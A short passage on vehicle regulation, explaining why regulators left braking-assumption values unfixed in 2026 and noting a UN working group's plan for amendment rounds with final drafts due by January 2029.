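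Regulators had good reason not to fix the values in 2026, since no single braking assumption suits both icy roads and dense traffic. They may still add them later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. By then, assessors will have seen which assumptions developers make and how widely those assumptions differ.
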